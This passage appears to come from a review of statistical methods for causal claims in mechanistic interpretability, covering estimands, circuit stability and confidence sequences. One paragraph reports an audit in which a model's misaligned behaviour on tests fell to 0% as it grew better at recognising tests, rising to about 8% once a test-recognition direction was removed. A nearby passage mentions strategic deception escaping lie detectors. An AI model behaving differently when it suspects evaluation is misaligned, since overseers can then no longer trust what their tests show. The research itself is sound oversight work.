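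Trained networks can also have several locations that are each enough to change the model's preference, so none of them is the unique location. Yavuz asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate name, Simba. Where this worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the preference alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

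## What checks does a multi-level claim need?

Before combining results from several levels, a researcher has to state each experiment's estimand, the exact quantity it is meant to measure. "The importance of head L9H9" is too vague, because that head had a much larger effect under denoising than under noising in the name-identification task. A precise estimand would be the average rise in GPT-2 small's score difference between the two names when the researcher replaces L9H9's activation in the baseline run with its activation from the changed input.

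A full statement also gives:

- the input pairs, and which input in each pair is the baseline;
- the component, such as a whole layer, a single position or a learned direction;
- the value that replaces its activation, and the run that supplies this value;
- the output measure, such as a difference in scores or a ratio of probabilities;
- the population the average describes, such as prompts from one template in one trained network.

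### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues classify interpretability claims using Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question. Their example is a language model that refuses some harmful requests.

| Kind | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer |
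| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this particular prompt. Would it have refused with different activations? | For this prompt, the change would have caused a refusal |

A positive answer to one question doesn't settle the next. For example, an average effect doesn't show what happened to a particular prompt. If an intervention raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60%, it may have switched 20% of the prompts from compliance to refusal, or switched 30% to refusal and 10% to compliance.

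In a network without randomness, a patched run directly shows what the network would have done on that prompt under the intervention, so Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic in considering counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. All four levels therefore give counterfactual evidence about individual input pairs, and interventional evidence when the researcher averages over many pairs. A single patched run can't show whether the result extends to other prompts, or whether other components could have produced it too.

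### How often do claims go beyond the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues applied the scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, they compared the kind of evidence the method provides with the kind the wording implies. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a reading stronger than the evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. In 12.4% of claims, the wording was two steps too strong, for example when the evidence was a probing result and the claim was that the model "encodes" a concept.

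The figure depends heavily on who does the coding. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with some human review. With a fixed prompt, the same model found a gap in only 41.9% of claims, and six other models found one in 34.4% to 65.6%. Agreement about the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. They didn't choose the papers at random, and they coded "may encode" as if it were "encodes". When they stopped counting gaps that came only from conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47.0%.

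Their rules also conflict. The codebook classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist they offer other researchers classifies it as an association. The codebook also classifies "the circuit" as counterfactual, although they explain elsewhere that uniqueness is separate from the kind of evidence. Calling a patching result "the circuit" requires ruling out other circuits, which a counterfactual experiment on one circuit wouldn't do.

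Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions that connect an experiment to its conclusion. For instance, patching supports a claim about a network's normal mechanism only if the patch doesn't activate an otherwise inactive route. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but their two coders read only abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. A smaller audit, in which one coder also searched the main text of ten papers, found no dedicated section either, though six papers discussed their assumptions in part.

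Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. The clamping test is one such check for dormant routes.

### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers think this effort is often misplaced. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to track a practical goal.

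One of their examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer, Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The audit only needed to show that changing the direction changes the behaviour, which is a level 2 result. It didn't matter whether the direction was unique or where the model computed it.

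Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They recommend continued testing on different data, while Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state assumptions from which they can predict failures. Joshi and colleagues have not yet shown that such assumptions can predict failures in advance.

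The pragmatic view is convincing for claims about control, within the conditions tested, but a researcher who claims to have located a computation still needs further checks. When the aim is understanding, Nanda and colleagues themselves accept a falsifiable prediction as the proxy task, so the two sides recommend much the same thing.

### Sampling inputs, networks and components

A patching effect on one input pair is an exact number, but its average over a population is an estimate. For a claim about one trained network, the sample consists of inputs. For a claim about an architecture, it also consists of trained networks, because all the measurements on one network share the accidents of its training run. With k networks and n inputs for each, the standard error of the average is:

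standard error = √(s_net²/k + s_in²/(k·n))

Here s_net is the standard deviation between networks and s_in is the standard deviation between inputs. Suppose s_net is 0.1, s_in is 0.5, and a researcher tests three networks on 1,000 inputs each. The standard error is 0.058. Doubling the number of inputs leaves it at 0.058, while doubling the number of networks lowers it to 0.041.

Testing many components creates false positives. If none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small mattered, a test with a 5% error rate would select about seven of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00035 per head. In practice most heads have some tiny effect, which becomes statistically significant with enough inputs. Testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size chosen beforehand is therefore more useful.

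Selecting the highest-scoring components also leads researchers to overestimate their effects. Suppose all 144 heads have a true effect of 0.1, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring head will typically have a measured effect of about 0.36, but the expected result of measuring it again on new inputs is 0.1. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing components on one set of inputs and reporting their effects on another.

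Pooling datasets can reverse a result, as it did for the correlation between CES and disentanglement in the image study. Researchers should calculate results for each dataset or prompt template separately before averaging them.

### How much do circuits vary between samples?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They bootstrapped 100 datasets, drawing each from the original with replacement, and used each one to search for a circuit. They calculated the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, and Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about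 72% of their connections, and 0.8 means they share 89%.

Part of the variation comes from the effects themselves. When every connection in GPT-2 small was patched exactly, a connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. An average over 100 inputs would then have a standard error of 5% of the mean, so this variation alone needn't make a circuit unstable. But gradient-based estimates varied more: their standard deviation often exceeded their mean, and a small change in score can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion.

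The analysis settings also affect which circuit is found. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the year-comparison task. The circuits shared only three connections, a figure we calculated from the published overlap of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs.

Better estimates can reduce some of this instability. The usual gradient method multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope between the two inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the slope at each step by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there, while the slope is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The usual method multiplies the total change of 1 by the average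 slope of 1 and gives 1. The correct contribution is 2, because the activation changed only while the slope was 2. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from the stepwise method overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method.

They also found that, for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. Better estimates can't solve this problem, because a researcher who pools both groups could get a circuit that is stable under resampling but describes neither group. Méloux and colleagues report a fairly high average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, but that average excludes subject–verb agreement, which they didn't paraphrase.

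Extreme scores on single prompts are less worrying because Wu and colleagues traced most of them to the familiar problem of dividing by a total effect close to zero.

### Intervals that stay valid while data arrive

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. If the researcher instead checks the result after every 100 patches and stops when it looks good, the interval will miss the true average more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true average is at least 95%, so the researcher can stop at any time.

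The method first requires a score between 0 and 1, a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The simplest version spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points. After n tests, the interval extends this far on either side of the average:

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6·0.05/(π²n²)

After 2,000 tests this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size. A second version also accounts for how much the scores vary. In Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small, it narrowed the interval to about 0.005.

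Those experiments tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for name identification. Copying a circuit's activations from the run with the correct answer recovered 96% to 97% of the effect on average. For the 13-head circuit, 357 tests were enough to establish a recovery of at least 95%. The 3-head circuit of name movers recovered almost as much, 96.4%. Earlier heads help compute the answer that name movers carry, so even a precisely measured recovery doesn't locate the whole computation.

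Asiaee also tested smaller versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, scoring each by how often it still agreed with the full network after matching swaps of neuron values between two images. One version, which kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer, agreed in 99.0% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A report of "99% fidelity" would therefore be meaningless without the swap probability.

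A researcher may also want to run more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep the average unbiased, they then weight each result by the intended probability of that intervention divided by the probability actually used. For example, if a type of swap should make up 10% of the tests but makes up 50%, each of its results gets a weight of 0.2. However, in a comparison with five runs per method, ordinary random sampling needed the lowest median number of tests, both to confirm high fidelity and to establish low fidelity.

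These intervals measure only the error from sampling inputs and interventions on a given network. As Asiaee points out, they can't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest.

### Predicting results on new networks

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, samples networks as well. The procedure, called Predict–Intervene–Validate, has three stages:

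1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on networks that played no part in developing it.
2. Intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls for other explanations.
3. Test whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without retuning anything.

Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that feed their hidden state back in at each step. The proposed mechanism involved hidden dimensions that don't vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the positive cases. Altering its weights broke the mechanism in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

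The rejections are at least as informative. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet thresholds that Bugaud had registered in advance, and a check that approved nearly every hypothesis would be of little use. Training hundreds of new networks is practical at this size, but not for large language models, where researchers could use only new prompts and the few models available.

### A worked report

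For the example network, the estimand is the part of the change in the output measure y that passes through each latent variable when the input a changes from its baseline of 0 to 1. The total effect of this change on y is 4. At level 2, the researcher switches each variable between 0 and 1. At levels 3 and 4, the researcher uses replacement values from the other run.

| Measurement | z1 | z2 | z3 | z4 |
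|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: response to a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 2: size of the change in y, at a = 0 and a = 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Level 3: effect that appears with denoising | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 4: fraction of the total effect lost with noising | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 4: mediated interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network has only two possible inputs and the experiments cover both, so the results need no confidence intervals. These results describe only this network, not others trained in the same way.

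The measurements support the claim that when a changes from 0 to 1, y rises by 4 units, of which z1 carries 2 if the other variables keep their baseline values and 3 if they take their changed values.

These experiments don't support the claim that the network computes its response to a in z1. Part of a's effect passes through z2, and z1 only copies a. The output formula then multiplies z1 and z2, and none of the experiments intervened there.
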